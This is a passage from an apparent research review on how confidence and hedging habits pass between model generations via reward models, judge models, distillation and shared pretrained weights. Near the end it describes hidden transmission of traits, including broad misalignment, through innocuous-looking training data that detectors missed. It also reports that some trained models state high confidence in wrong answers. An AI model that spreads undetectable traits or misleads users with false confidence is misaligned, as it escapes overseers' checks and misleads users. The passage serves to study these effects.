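$$-\log \sigma\big(R(c,h) - R(c,l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(R(r,l) - R(r,h)\big)$$

This teaches the scorer to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. After this training, the Llama scorer preferred high confidence on 38% of poor answers, down from 94%. Its ability to pick the better of two ordinary answers barely changed.

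PPO-C leaves the scorer alone and corrects the scores. It removes the confidence rating from the answer, obtains a score r̂ for what remains, and compares that score with a running average r̄ of recent ones. With the confidence s rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the final reward is

$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

Suppose the running average score is 2. An answer that scores 3 gets a reward of 3.8 if the model gave 90% confidence and 2.4 if it gave 20%. An answer that scores 1 gets 0.2 at 90% confidence and 1.6 at 20%. The model therefore gets more reward by stating high confidence in answers that score above average and low confidence in those that score below it. PPO-C needs no answer key, but it will reward confidence in a fluent wrong answer that scores above average.

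Leng and colleagues tested the results on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Averaged over both models and all these tests, their figures are:

| Training | Expected calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.378 | 56.7% |
| PPO, ordinary prompts | 0.362 | 59.4% |
| PPO, some prompts asking for confidence | 0.388 | 59.2% |
| PPO-M | 0.307 | 59.9% |
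| PPO-C | 0.298 | 59.7% |

The comparison between PPO-M and the version above it in the table is the best evidence that a scorer can change a model's confidence. Both used prompts asking for confidence and differed only in the scorer. The repaired scorer led to lower calibration error in all 24 combinations of model, test and prompting style. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the Llama model's error with step-by-step reasoning fell from 0.554 to 0.428.

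The evidence that the original scorer made the models worse is weaker. Leng and colleagues say ordinary PPO harms calibration, but in their results calibration error rose in 11 combinations and fell in 13. When some prompts asked for confidence, the error rose in 15 and averaged only 0.01 above the starting point. Higher accuracy probably hid some of the harm, because an overconfident model looks better calibrated when it gets more answers right. But most of the error was there before any reward model was used. PPO-M also both removes a bias and teaches the scorer to reward good calibration, so its gains don't measure the damage the old scorer did.

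In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found no harm in a similar setting. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps against the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, one of the scorers that preferred direct wrong answers in the hedging test. The model's stated confidence stayed at about 0.80, and its accuracy on trivia questions didn't change.

One possible reason is that Meta had already put this model through preference training, which may have left few hedges to remove. Another is that this scorer was the best of the five at matching confidence to correctness. When Fein and colleagues had each scorer choose among "low", "medium" and "high" labels, this scorer's choices had a correlation of 0.35 with whether it could identify the right answer, compared with about zero for an older scorer from OpenAssistant. A scorer can penalize hedges and still distinguish,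 to some extent, when high confidence is appropriate.

When Lamparth and colleagues added their strongest penalty for long answers, answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170, stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on trivia fell from 56% to 41%. The researchers suggest that penalizing length discourages hedging. If so, a developer who penalizes length to reduce inherited wordiness could strengthen inherited confidence without changing the reward model.

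### Judge models and hedged answers

Judge models, which either stand in for a reward model or produce the comparisons that train one, may share the bias. *EMBER*, a benchmark from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), measures what hedges do to their verdicts. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a model's reply, and had to mark the reply correct or incorrect. The researchers added hedges without changing the substance of the replies. These are the shares of 844 correct replies from GPT-4 that each judge accepted:

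| Judge | Plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

Most AI judges penalized hedges even when they were given the right answer to compare against, though GPT-4 Turbo was slightly more lenient toward hedged replies. Some of the added phrases were strong, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge could mistake for a refusal. Human judges did not make that mistake, agreeing with the answer key 87.3% of the time on plain replies and 87.0% on hedged ones. The human test was small, with 100 questions and three people for each version.

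GPT-4o's result matters here because GPT-4o graded the answers for OLMo 2's preference data. It did better when choosing between a right and a wrong answer, a task closer to that grading. It chose the right one 93.3% of the time when both were plain and 88.3% when only the right one had a hedge. Hedges seem to hurt an answer's chances more when neither answer is clearly wrong, as is often the case in preference data. With Llama 3 70B as judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time when GPT-4o's answers contained hedges.

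The same preference appears in a less factual setting. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), several language models graded job interview answers. Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610, and every model scored hedged answers lower.

Newer judges can favor hedging instead, at least in descriptions of images. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* edited 96 replies about pictures, changing phrases like "there is" to "there appears to be" and adding openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image". Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 all scored the edited replies higher, by 0.17 to 0.20 points on average. Because the two edits were made together, the formal openings may account for as much of the gain as the hedges.

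The same researchers also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on the preference data in which the answers a judge favored contained 1.48 times as many hedges as those it rejected. After training, the model used 2.3 times as many hedges as before, and "seems to be" appeared 4.1 times as often. Some of this increase may have come from the wording of the 12 models that wrote the answers rather than from the judge's choices. The result is still the most direct evidence that training can amplify a judge's preference for hedging.

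### What developers and researchers reuse

Reuse is easy to document in open research. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of how reward models treat African American Language, lists reward models with the public datasets used to train them. The datasets include UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022. Leng and colleagues used all three to build the data for repairing their reward models. A choice someone made for Anthropic in 2022 can therefore affect models that Anthropic did not help build.

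Developers also reuse finished reward models. Fein and colleagues found biases in the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, and Lamparth and colleagues then used that reward model to train another model. It topped a public leaderboard when Fein and colleagues' study appeared, which gives other developers a reason to choose it. Lamparth and colleagues took their prompts from UltraFeedback, but the model they were training wrote new answers and the reward model scored them, so UltraFeedback's existing ratings played no direct part.

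Developers may also copy a method without copying its data. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 expanded the method of UltraFeedback, in which a strong model rates other models' answers. Olmo 3 used a shortcut that prefers a large Qwen3 model's answers to a small one's. Hugging Face independently arrived at the same shortcut for its open model SmolLM 3. Two unrelated models could therefore share a habit because both learned from the same contrast between a large model's answers and a small one's.

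All of these examples involve reuse across projects, which is different from one company keeping a grader for its next model. The Olmo series is the clearest public case for examining the second kind of reuse, and its developers switched judges between OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. None of the studies above establishes whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google reuses reward models from one commercial generation to the next, so this part of the case remains a guess for the most widely used models.

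### What happens when developers retrain the scorer

Developers often train a new reward model for a new generation because, as Leng and colleagues note, a reward model typically starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model it will later score. If they discard the old reward model, it can't directly pass on habits of confidence and hedging.

The comparisons used to train the old reward model can still carry the habit. In the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting gap depends on the raters' recorded choices, not on which network is fitted to them. So if a new scorer fits the same 55% split as well as the old one did, it would learn about the same 0.20 gap, and the next model would again go from hedging 20% of the time to about 3%.

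The closest experimental evidence comes from Fein and colleagues. Three of their five scorers came from the same Skywork training pipeline but started from different base models, and all three preferred direct wrong answers to hedged ones. Changing the base model evidently doesn't remove the bias. But the other two scorers, from other developers, had it too, so the Skywork comparison data may not be the source.

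The tests with confidence numbers also suggest another source of the bias. Preference datasets rarely contain such numbers, so reward models can't have learned to favor "Confidence: 9" just by copying raters' choices about it. They may have extended a general bias against doubt, or inherited the preference from their base models. If the base model is responsible, a developer could discard every old comparison and still get a reward model with the same bias.

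Retraining can change a bias when developers set out to change it. The older OpenAssistant scorer in Fein and colleagues' study favored long answers. Several newer scorers, whose developers had curated the data to remove that preference, overcorrected and penalized length. But these newer scorers still marked down hedges. A bias that developers don't look for may survive several rounds of retraining while others change.

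Replacing the old comparisons with new ones may not help if an older model picks the preferred answers. If that model penalizes hedges, its choices would teach the new reward model to do the same. Lambert notes that GPT-4 prefers answers that resemble its own, a bias that could favor an older model's style even if the judge neither rewarded nor penalized hedging in itself.

The image-description experiment shows one step of this process, in which a judge's labels affect a trained model's wording. None of these studies then had the trained model judge answers for a successor. The claim that an older judge can restore a bias across generations therefore combines two findings from separate experiments, and the image-description experiment found that hedging increased.

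## The case that text written by earlier models carries the habit

An older model can influence a newer one by writing text for it to learn from, even if it never judges the newer model's answers. OLMo 2 Instruct wrote such text for Olmo 3. Training on a response makes the newer model more likely to produce the same words, including those that express doubt or confidence, such as "probably" and "I'm certain."

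A student model could acquire its teacher's confidence by copying the teacher's wording or probabilities. It could also learn to answer confidently on questions that only the teacher can answer correctly. Suppose a teacher can correctly answer 90 of 100 questions, states those answers plainly and hedges on the other ten. Its student can correctly answer only 60 of the 90. If the student copied the teacher's manner perfectly, it would hedge on the same ten questions and plainly state wrong answers to 30 others, where it should also have hedged.

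In several experiments, student models took on their teachers' confidence. It is less clear whether this usually leaves them worse calibrated than before. The most detailed study claims that it does, but its figures show the opposite on the tasks it trained the students on.

### Copying a teacher's probabilities

A student model can be trained on all the probabilities that a teacher model gives to possible next tokens, or only on the teacher's top choice. Suppose a teacher gives "Tuesday" 60%, "Monday" 30% and "Friday" 10%, and these figures match how often each word comes next. Training on the full probabilities moves the student toward the same figures. If the student is trained only on the top choice, the target is "Tuesday" every time, which moves its probability for that word toward 100% and makes it overconfident even though its teacher was perfectly calibrated.

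Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, found this difference in real models during pretraining. Their teachers were well calibrated, with expected calibration errors between 0.004 and 0.006. Students with 198 million parameters stayed well calibrated when they learned from the teacher's full probabilities, but became overconfident when they learned only from its top choice. The overconfidence was smaller with larger teachers, perhaps because a larger teacher's top choice is right more often. Increasing the training text from about 4 billion tokens to 128 billion improved calibration in the students that learned from full probabilities and worsened it in those that learned from top choices.

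Text that a teacher writes can fall between these two cases. When a model writes, a setting called temperature, τ, controls how strongly it favors likely tokens. It picks token i with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At τ = 1 the teacher would write "Tuesday" 60% of the time, and a student with enough text could learn the right figure. At τ = 0.5 the teacher would write "Tuesday" 78% of the time, and the student would learn that figure instead. So the developer's settings for producing the text can make a student overconfident even when the teacher isn't.

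An overconfident teacher can also pass on its overconfidence. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell (2026) trained DeBERTa-v3-base, a small model with 86 million parameters, in two ways on algebra problems with five answer choices. In ordinary distillation, the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave to the choices. In the other version, the probabilities came from a probe, a small network that reads the teacher's internal activations and had been trained to predict the right choice. Both students also learned from the answer key, which was given the same weight in each case.

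| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% | 29.8 |
| Student of the teacher | 48% | 26.6% | 21.4 |
| Probe | 52% | 50.3% | 1.7 |
| Student of the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% | 6.1 |

The two students differed only in the source of their probabilities, and changing that source cut the gap from 21 points to 6. This comes close to the test for inheritance, but the probe was trained on the answer key, so the swap also gave the student better information. A student trained on the answer key alone would show how much overconfidence arises without a teacher, but Brown and Russell report that student's accuracy, 29.3%, and not its confidence. Their result also concerns probabilities on multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show that a student would copy a phrase like "I'm certain" in a chat.

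A student may pick up where its teacher is unsure as well as how sure it is overall. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given to each token. They measured each model's uncertainty at every token by its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

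An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice at 99% to 1% has about 0.08 bits. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the student's entropy and the teacher's along the same text. In runs that improved the student's mathematics, this correlation rose along with the student's test scores. They also built artificial teachers by giving one model the entropy pattern of another while keeping its preferred tokens. The pattern from a successful teacher was enough to improve the student.

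The teacher didn't need to get the training problems right for the student to improve. One student averaged 25.5% on six mathematics tests before distillation. Its average rose to 31.6% after training on 7,000 problems that its teacher had failed, and to 29.9% after training on 7,000 that its teacher had solved. A developer who discards a predecessor's wrong answers may therefore still pass on much of how that model reasons, including where it considers alternatives.

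This evidence concerns the probabilities a model computes, not the confidence it states. High entropy in the middle of a proof may mean that "let" and "suppose" would both be good next words, which is different from doubt about the answer. The correlation also doesn't measure the overall level of entropy, so a student could match its teacher's pattern while having lower entropy at every step.

### Learning to guess from correct answers

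Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, gave an early account of how a student could learn to answer as if it knew more than it does. When a developer fine-tunes a model on questions and answers, some of the answers are already in the base model, and training brings them out. Others are unfamiliar, and the model has little to connect them with. It can still lower its training loss on these by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. If U is the set of unfamiliar examples and s_i is the target response for example i, the best blind guess is the distribution P that minimizes

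$$-\sum_{i \in U} \log P(s_i)$$

The blind guess gives each response a probability equal to its share of the unfamiliar examples. If 70% of those examples have the response "I don't know", the guess is "I don't know" with probability 70%. Kang and colleagues proposed that a model falls back on this guess whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

They tested the idea by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B. In one multiple-choice experiment, the correct letters for familiar questions were spread evenly from A to D, but the targets for unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On new questions, the model favored the right letter when the material was familiar. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions moved toward an even split between B and C.

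A second experiment compared three models trained on trivia questions. The first was trained on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to respond "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that response more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" responses, but they were not linked to how familiar the questions were. It abstained at about the same rate on familiar and unfamiliar test questions.

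The first version is the most troubling for developers because every answer in its training data was correct, so checking the teacher's facts wouldn't have helped. The student learned to guess by imitating answers it had no way of knowing.

Kang and colleagues found the same tendency in reward models. When all the unfamiliar answers in a reward model's training data were correct, it gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, including wrong ones. In reinforcement learning, how the model responded to unfamiliar questions depended on the scoring. It guessed when a right answer scored 2 points and both wrong answers and abstaining scored −3. When abstaining scored 0 instead, it abstained. A guess with probability p of being right scores 5p − 3 points on average, so under the second rule guessing scores better than abstaining only when p is above 0.6.

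Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested what happens when the answers reflect another model's knowledge. They asked LLaMA 7B and the larger LLaMA 13B a set of trivia questions. For each model, they built a training set containing the correct answer where the model had been right and "I don't know" where it had been wrong. They then fine-tuned the 7B model on each set, for one to five passes, and tested it on 17,524 new questions. Averaged over the five lengths of training, the results were:

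| Whose knowledge set the labels | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model's own | 7,043 | 704 | 9,777 |
| 13B model's | 7,830 | 1,491 | 8,202 |

Learning from the larger model's labels more than doubled the student's wrong answers, raising its hallucination rate from about 7% to 15%. The larger model determined only which questions were paired with an answer and which with "I don't know". The answers themselves came from the trivia dataset, so the student couldn't have copied a confident tone from the larger model.

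The student answered about 1,575 more questions and got half of them right, so the increase was not all bluffing. The larger model's set also contained fewer "I don't know" responses, so the student may simply have learned to abstain less often. Wee and Baghdadi didn't test a version with the same number of abstentions on different questions, which would have separated the two explanations. Their evidence comes from a single pair of models.

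Knowledge mismatch could teach a newer model to withhold facts it knows, because its predecessor usually knows less. If the older model honestly abstains wherever it is ignorant, it will write "I don't know" for facts that the newer one has learned, and the newer one would learn to do the same. Wee and Baghdadi describe this possibility but didn't test it. Mismatch would make the newer model guess more only if the older one had some advantage, such as a larger network, a search engine or an answer key. Otherwise, any extra guessing would have to come from learning the older model's own guesses.

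### A teacher that sees the solution

*The Illusion of Certainty* examines an extreme version of this mismatch, in which the teacher can see the solution. The teacher and student are the same model with different prompts. The student sees only the question, while the teacher also sees a worked example or a successful attempt. After each answer, the student states its confidence as a number, and training brings its probabilities closer to the teacher's. If p is the student's probability for a token v and q is the teacher's, training reduces the following quantity, summed over the tokens that the student wrote:

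$$\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum includes the tokens in the confidence statement. Suppose the student is equally likely to write 0.6 or 1.0, while the teacher, which has access to the solution, assigns them probabilities of 5% and 95%. This choice then adds 0.83 to the sum, and adds zero only if the student adopts the teacher's probabilities. Training therefore pushes the student to write 1.0 more often, even though it hasn't seen the solution that made the teacher confident.

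The paper supports this argument with three propositions. The first is that a student can't work out the teacher's chance of success from the question alone. Suppose a model answers a chemistry question correctly 40% of the time without help, 70% with a good hint and 10% with a bad one, and the two hints are equally common. The best prediction a student can make without seeing the hint is the average, 40%, which is also its own success rate.

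According to the second proposition, a teacher that has seen a solution concentrates its probability on fewer lines of reasoning, and a student that imitates it learns to do the same. The third proposition is that developers select helpful material, which biases the target upward. In the example, a teacher shown only good hints succeeds 70% of the time, and a student that learns to predict that rate will overstate its own chances by 30 points.

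The third proposition changes the meaning of the first. Once all the hints are good, the student's best prediction of the teacher's success is 70%, no longer the student's own success rate. Even a student that learned this target perfectly would be overconfident.

However, none of the propositions establishes that distillation widens the gap between confidence and accuracy. The student also learns from the solutions, so its accuracy can rise too. If training raised its success rate from 40% to 65% and its confidence from 65% to 70%, it would be more confident and better calibrated.

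Something like this happened in the experiments. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions and on using software tools. They used two methods: SDFT, which shows the teacher a worked example from the dataset, and SDPO, which shows it one of the model's own successful attempts. Each cell gives average confidence and accuracy in percent, with the gap in brackets:

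| Model and task | Before | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 89.7 and 31.0 (58.7) | 97.2 and 49.1 (48.1) | 93.5 and 80.6 (12.9) |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 97.1 and 64.7 (32.4) | 99.6 and 67.6 (32.0) | 97.3 and 66.2 (31.1) |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 83.1 and 33.8 (49.3) | 88.2 and 45.2 (43.0) | 94.9 and 63.0 (31.9) |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | 91.1 and 54.4 (36.7) | 98.1 and 67.6 (30.5) | 98.5 and 68.0 (30.5) |

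Confidence rose in all eight cases, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them narrowed each time. Expected calibration error also fell in every case. *The Illusion of Certainty* nonetheless describes these results as a systematic worsening of overconfidence, with a wider gap in almost every setting.

The rise in confidence can still harm users. After SDFT, Qwen3-8B stated an average confidence of 99.6% on the tool tasks but failed about a third of them. Even if it had been 100% confident in every success, its confidence in the failures would have averaged nearly 99%, so a user could hardly tell the two apart by their confidence. The researchers measured how often a right answer received strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. That share fell from 40% to 9% here, but of the other seven cases, it fell in one and rose in six.

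The results on unfamiliar material support the paper's claim better. The researchers trained both models on tool use with SDFT and then tested them on chemistry. Olmo's confidence rose from 83.1% to 90.3% while its accuracy slipped from 33.8% to 32.9%, so the gap between the two widened by about 8 points. Qwen3-8B gained both confidence and accuracy, and its gap widened by less than 1 point. At least for Olmo, the confidence carried over to a new subject without the skill, as one would expect of an epistemic habit.

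It is less clear that the teacher's access to the solution caused the high confidence. The researchers also trained both models with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards right answers and has no teacher. GRPO's calibration error was higher than SDPO's in three of the four comparisons. On science questions, Olmo's calibration error was 0.353 with GRPO and 0.286 with SDPO. The two methods differ in other ways too, but a model can evidently become overconfident without a teacher that has the solution.

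SDFT may also raise confidence through plain copying. The worked example in the teacher's prompt ends with the line "Confidence: 1.0", and the teacher may be repeating that number. The experiment can't distinguish this from mismatched knowledge, where the teacher is confident because it has seen the solution.

### Replacing the teacher's confidence

The remedy in *The Illusion of Certainty*, called CaOPD, keeps the teacher's reasoning and replaces its confidence. For each training question, the student makes K attempts without seeing the solution, and a program checks them. The target confidence is the share it got right:

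$$\hat{\mu}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(x, a_k)$$

Here R is 1 if attempt a_k at question x is right and 0 otherwise. The researchers usually made eight attempts. If three were right, they wrote a confidence of 0.375 both at the end of the student's answer and in the teacher's prompt, then ran distillation as before. They repeated the attempts throughout training, so the target rose as the student improved.

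The method changed the gap between confidence and accuracy as follows, in percentage points. A negative gap means that the model was underconfident.

| Model and task | SDFT | SDFT with CaOPD | SDPO | SDPO with CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 48.1 | −11.8 | 12.9 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 32.0 | −0.7 | 31.1 | −5.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 43.0 | 8.1 | 31.9 | 22.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | 30.5 | 17.0 | 30.5 | 11.0 |

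Accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points and in some cases rose by more than 4. On science questions, Qwen3-8B reached 80.3% accuracy with SDPO with CaOPD, compared with 65.8% and 61.6% with two methods that instead penalized poor calibration during reinforcement learning. All three had similar calibration errors.

Changing the stated confidence in the target while keeping the teacher's reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's average confidence on science questions from 97.2% to 38.2% under SDFT. This is the study's best evidence that the target carries the confidence. But the change also taught better calibration, as Leng and colleagues' repaired reward model did, so the size of the drop doesn't measure how much overconfidence the teacher had passed on.

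Olmo was still overconfident in all four cases, and Qwen3-8B became slightly underconfident. For Qwen3-8B on science questions with SDPO, the average gap between confidence and accuracy nearly closed, but calibration error fell only from 0.157 to 0.141. The average can look right even when the model is too sure on some questions and not sure enough on others. The correction also transferred poorly for Olmo. After training on tool use with CaOPD, it stated 75.2% confidence on chemistry questions and got 38.1% right.

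CaOPD needs a way to grade the attempts. Where no program can check an answer, the researchers suggest counting how often the student agrees with an answer from the teacher that saw the solution. For Qwen3-8B with SDFT, this worked nearly as well as grading by a program, with a calibration error of 0.271 on science questions compared with 0.266. The method would be less useful if the teacher were an older model that hadn't seen the solution, because the student could become confident about errors both models make.

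### Students doing longer tasks

A student model that copies a well-calibrated teacher may still be poorly calibrated, particularly when the models work as agents, taking many steps to finish a task. Lin and colleagues point out that confidence estimates suited to the teacher's work may not suit the student's. The student makes different mistakes, so it reaches situations the teacher rarely encountered. It may also fail in situations the teacher could have handled.

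Small differences in ability can have large effects over a long task. Suppose a teacher gets each step right 99% of the time and its student 97%. If errors are independent and a single error makes the task fail, the teacher will finish a 50-step task about 61% of the time and the student about 22%. A student that copied its teacher's well-calibrated 61% confidence in finishing the task would be overconfident by about 39 points. Real errors are often related and agents can sometimes recover, so the actual gap could be larger or smaller.

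On-policy distillation might help, because the student learns from situations it reaches itself, but Lin and colleagues found no test of this. None of the 120 core papers in their survey measured whether a distilled agent's confidence in finishing a whole task matched its success rate on its own runs.

The experiments on shorter tasks also leave out much of what happens between generations. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, the teacher and student are the same model, and in the other studies the teacher is a contemporary of the student or comes from a different family. None of them measures how often phrases such as "I think" appear in a predecessor's text and then in its successor's answers, and none uses a student to teach a third model.

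## The case that shared pretrained weights carry the habit

When a developer builds a new generation on the same pretrained weights as the last, the new models start out with any tendency to guess or sound sure that those weights hold. This is true even if the developer hires new raters, retires its old reward models and deletes all the text that earlier models wrote. Ettinger and colleagues, however, pretrained a new base for Olmo 3, so nothing could pass to it directly through OLMo 2's weights.

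The case rests partly on scale. A pretraining run of 5 trillion tokens is 50,000 times larger than a set of 100,000 preference pairs at 1,000 tokens a pair. Fine-tuning can also work with very little data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which 1,000 good examples were enough to bring out strong abilities that the base model presumably already had.

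The formula for optimal preference training also supports this view, because it only reweights the starting model's probabilities. Suppose that, on questions they can't answer, one base model abstains 30% of the time and another 1%. If the same reward multiplies the odds of abstaining by five, the first will abstain 68% of the time and the second only 5%.

If later training mostly adjusts what a model learned in pretraining, two finished models with the same base should resemble each other more than two that share only their later training data.

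### Swapping fine-tuning data between base models

Itzhak and colleagues tested this prediction on cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment. They did not measure calibration or hedging. Their base models were OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and T5's developers had fine-tuned it on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on each dataset separately, and repeated every combination with three random seeds to measure how much the results varied by chance.

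They scored the models on 32 biases. To test anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, with or without first asking whether it would allocate more than 74%. The score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to run from −1 to 1. A model unaffected by the 74% would score about zero.

Each model then had a list of 32 scores, and the researchers compared how far apart the lists were. They also calculated a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are tight and well separated.

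| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| Fine-tuning data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Random assignment | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

Models with different bases were about 12% farther apart than models with the same base, while different fine-tuning data made a difference of only 4%. The base clearly mattered more, although the groups were loose, with a silhouette score of 0.104. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other people had fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or another set of conversations.

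On one test of whether believable conclusions sway a model's judgment of logical arguments, both base models scored near zero, with OLMo at 0.04 and T5 at −0.03. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the fine-tuning datasets, most OLMo models stayed negative and most T5 models stayed positive. The base model seems to have determined the direction of a bias that it barely showed before fine-tuning. Overconfidence could work the same way, so a well-calibrated base model could still be a cause of overconfidence after fine-tuning.

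OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture and pretraining data, while two successive base models from one developer would probably be more alike. The experiment also covered only fine-tuning on sample responses, not preference training or reinforcement learning, the stages that harmed calibration in *Know When You're Wrong*.

### Reward models built on different bases

A base model can also influence its successors through the reward models that developers build on it. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Scoring every token finds each model's highest-scoring one-token answers overall, not just the best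 of a sample.

The study used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and measured how the scorers ranked words from two lists that psychologists use. The agency list covers individual achievement, with words like "success" and "ability", and the communion list covers relationships, with words like "love" and "family".

When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based scorers ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based scorers did, and Gemma-based scorers ranked communion words higher. When the question was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40–0.43, a medium-sized effect in which the averages are about four-tenths of a standard deviation apart. On average, the Gemma group's ten highest-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama group's included 3.67 communion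 words and 2.33 agency words.

Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities the language models themselves assigned to these words. The split appeared in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and in their pretrained bases, so it began before any preference training.

To look for differences without choosing the words in advance, they used the formula for optimal preference training in reverse. Any two models can stand in for the "before" and "after" of a training run, and the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities then gives the reward that would turn one into the other, up to a constant and a scale. Very rare tokens can have huge ratios that make no difference in practice, so the researchers weighted each token by its average probability:

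$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

Here p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. A word with a probability of 20% in Gemma and 60% in Llama would score 0.44. A junk token with a probability of one in a trillion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama has a far larger log ratio, 13.8, but would score only 0.000007. Among the about 85,500 tokens that both chat models share, "Freedom" scored highest and, apart from a formatting mark, "Love" scored lowest. "Freedom" also outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models of various sizes.

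The ten released scorers differed in their training as well as their base models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used identical preference data and settings for both. When they trained on about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two scorers narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. They also trained scorers on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a different dataset. More data shrank the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs to shrink it much.

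Even that may not always be enough. A scorer built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. Two scorers from another team, also built on Llama and Gemma, still differed markedly after more than 630,000. That team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may preserve its preferences too.

A developer who trains a new reward model on new ratings may therefore still carry over old preferences. If the reward model starts as a copy of a model built on the old base, it starts with that base's preferences, and the ratings have to overcome them. The old base would then influence the next generation both as its starting point and through its reward model. Many of the ratings would do little to change preferences about hedging, because so few of the older comparisons involve a hedge.

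However, the evidence on hedging itself does not show such a split between base models. Fein and colleagues' three Skywork scorers were all biased against hedges, even though they had different base models. Scoring single tokens couldn't easily reveal a split, because a hedge such as "I think it's" spans several tokens.

### A liking for owls that passes through numbers

A shared base can also let a trait pass through seemingly unrelated text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every reply that didn't fit a strict numbers-only format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about owls, and its preference for owls rose substantially.

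The effect also occurred with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. One teacher, fine-tuned on insecure code, had become broadly misaligned, meaning it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers trained a student only on this teacher's correct and harmless-looking reasoning, but the student still became misaligned. Neither language models nor the researchers could reliably find signs of the traits in the data.

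Transfer mostly failed when the teacher and student had different base models. Training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano affected another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other. Cloud and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. If so, at least some commercial models share their starting weights. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), the Nature version of the study, gives the condition for transfer as having the same or "behaviourally matched" base models.

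Cloud and colleagues also prove that one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher, provided that both began with the same weights. The reason is easiest to see when the teacher differs only slightly from the base. Let d be the list of weight changes that turned the base into the teacher, and let J describe how the outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. A step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd. Multiplying this change by d shows whether the two point the same way:

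$$d \cdot (\eta J^{\top} J d) = \eta \,\lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

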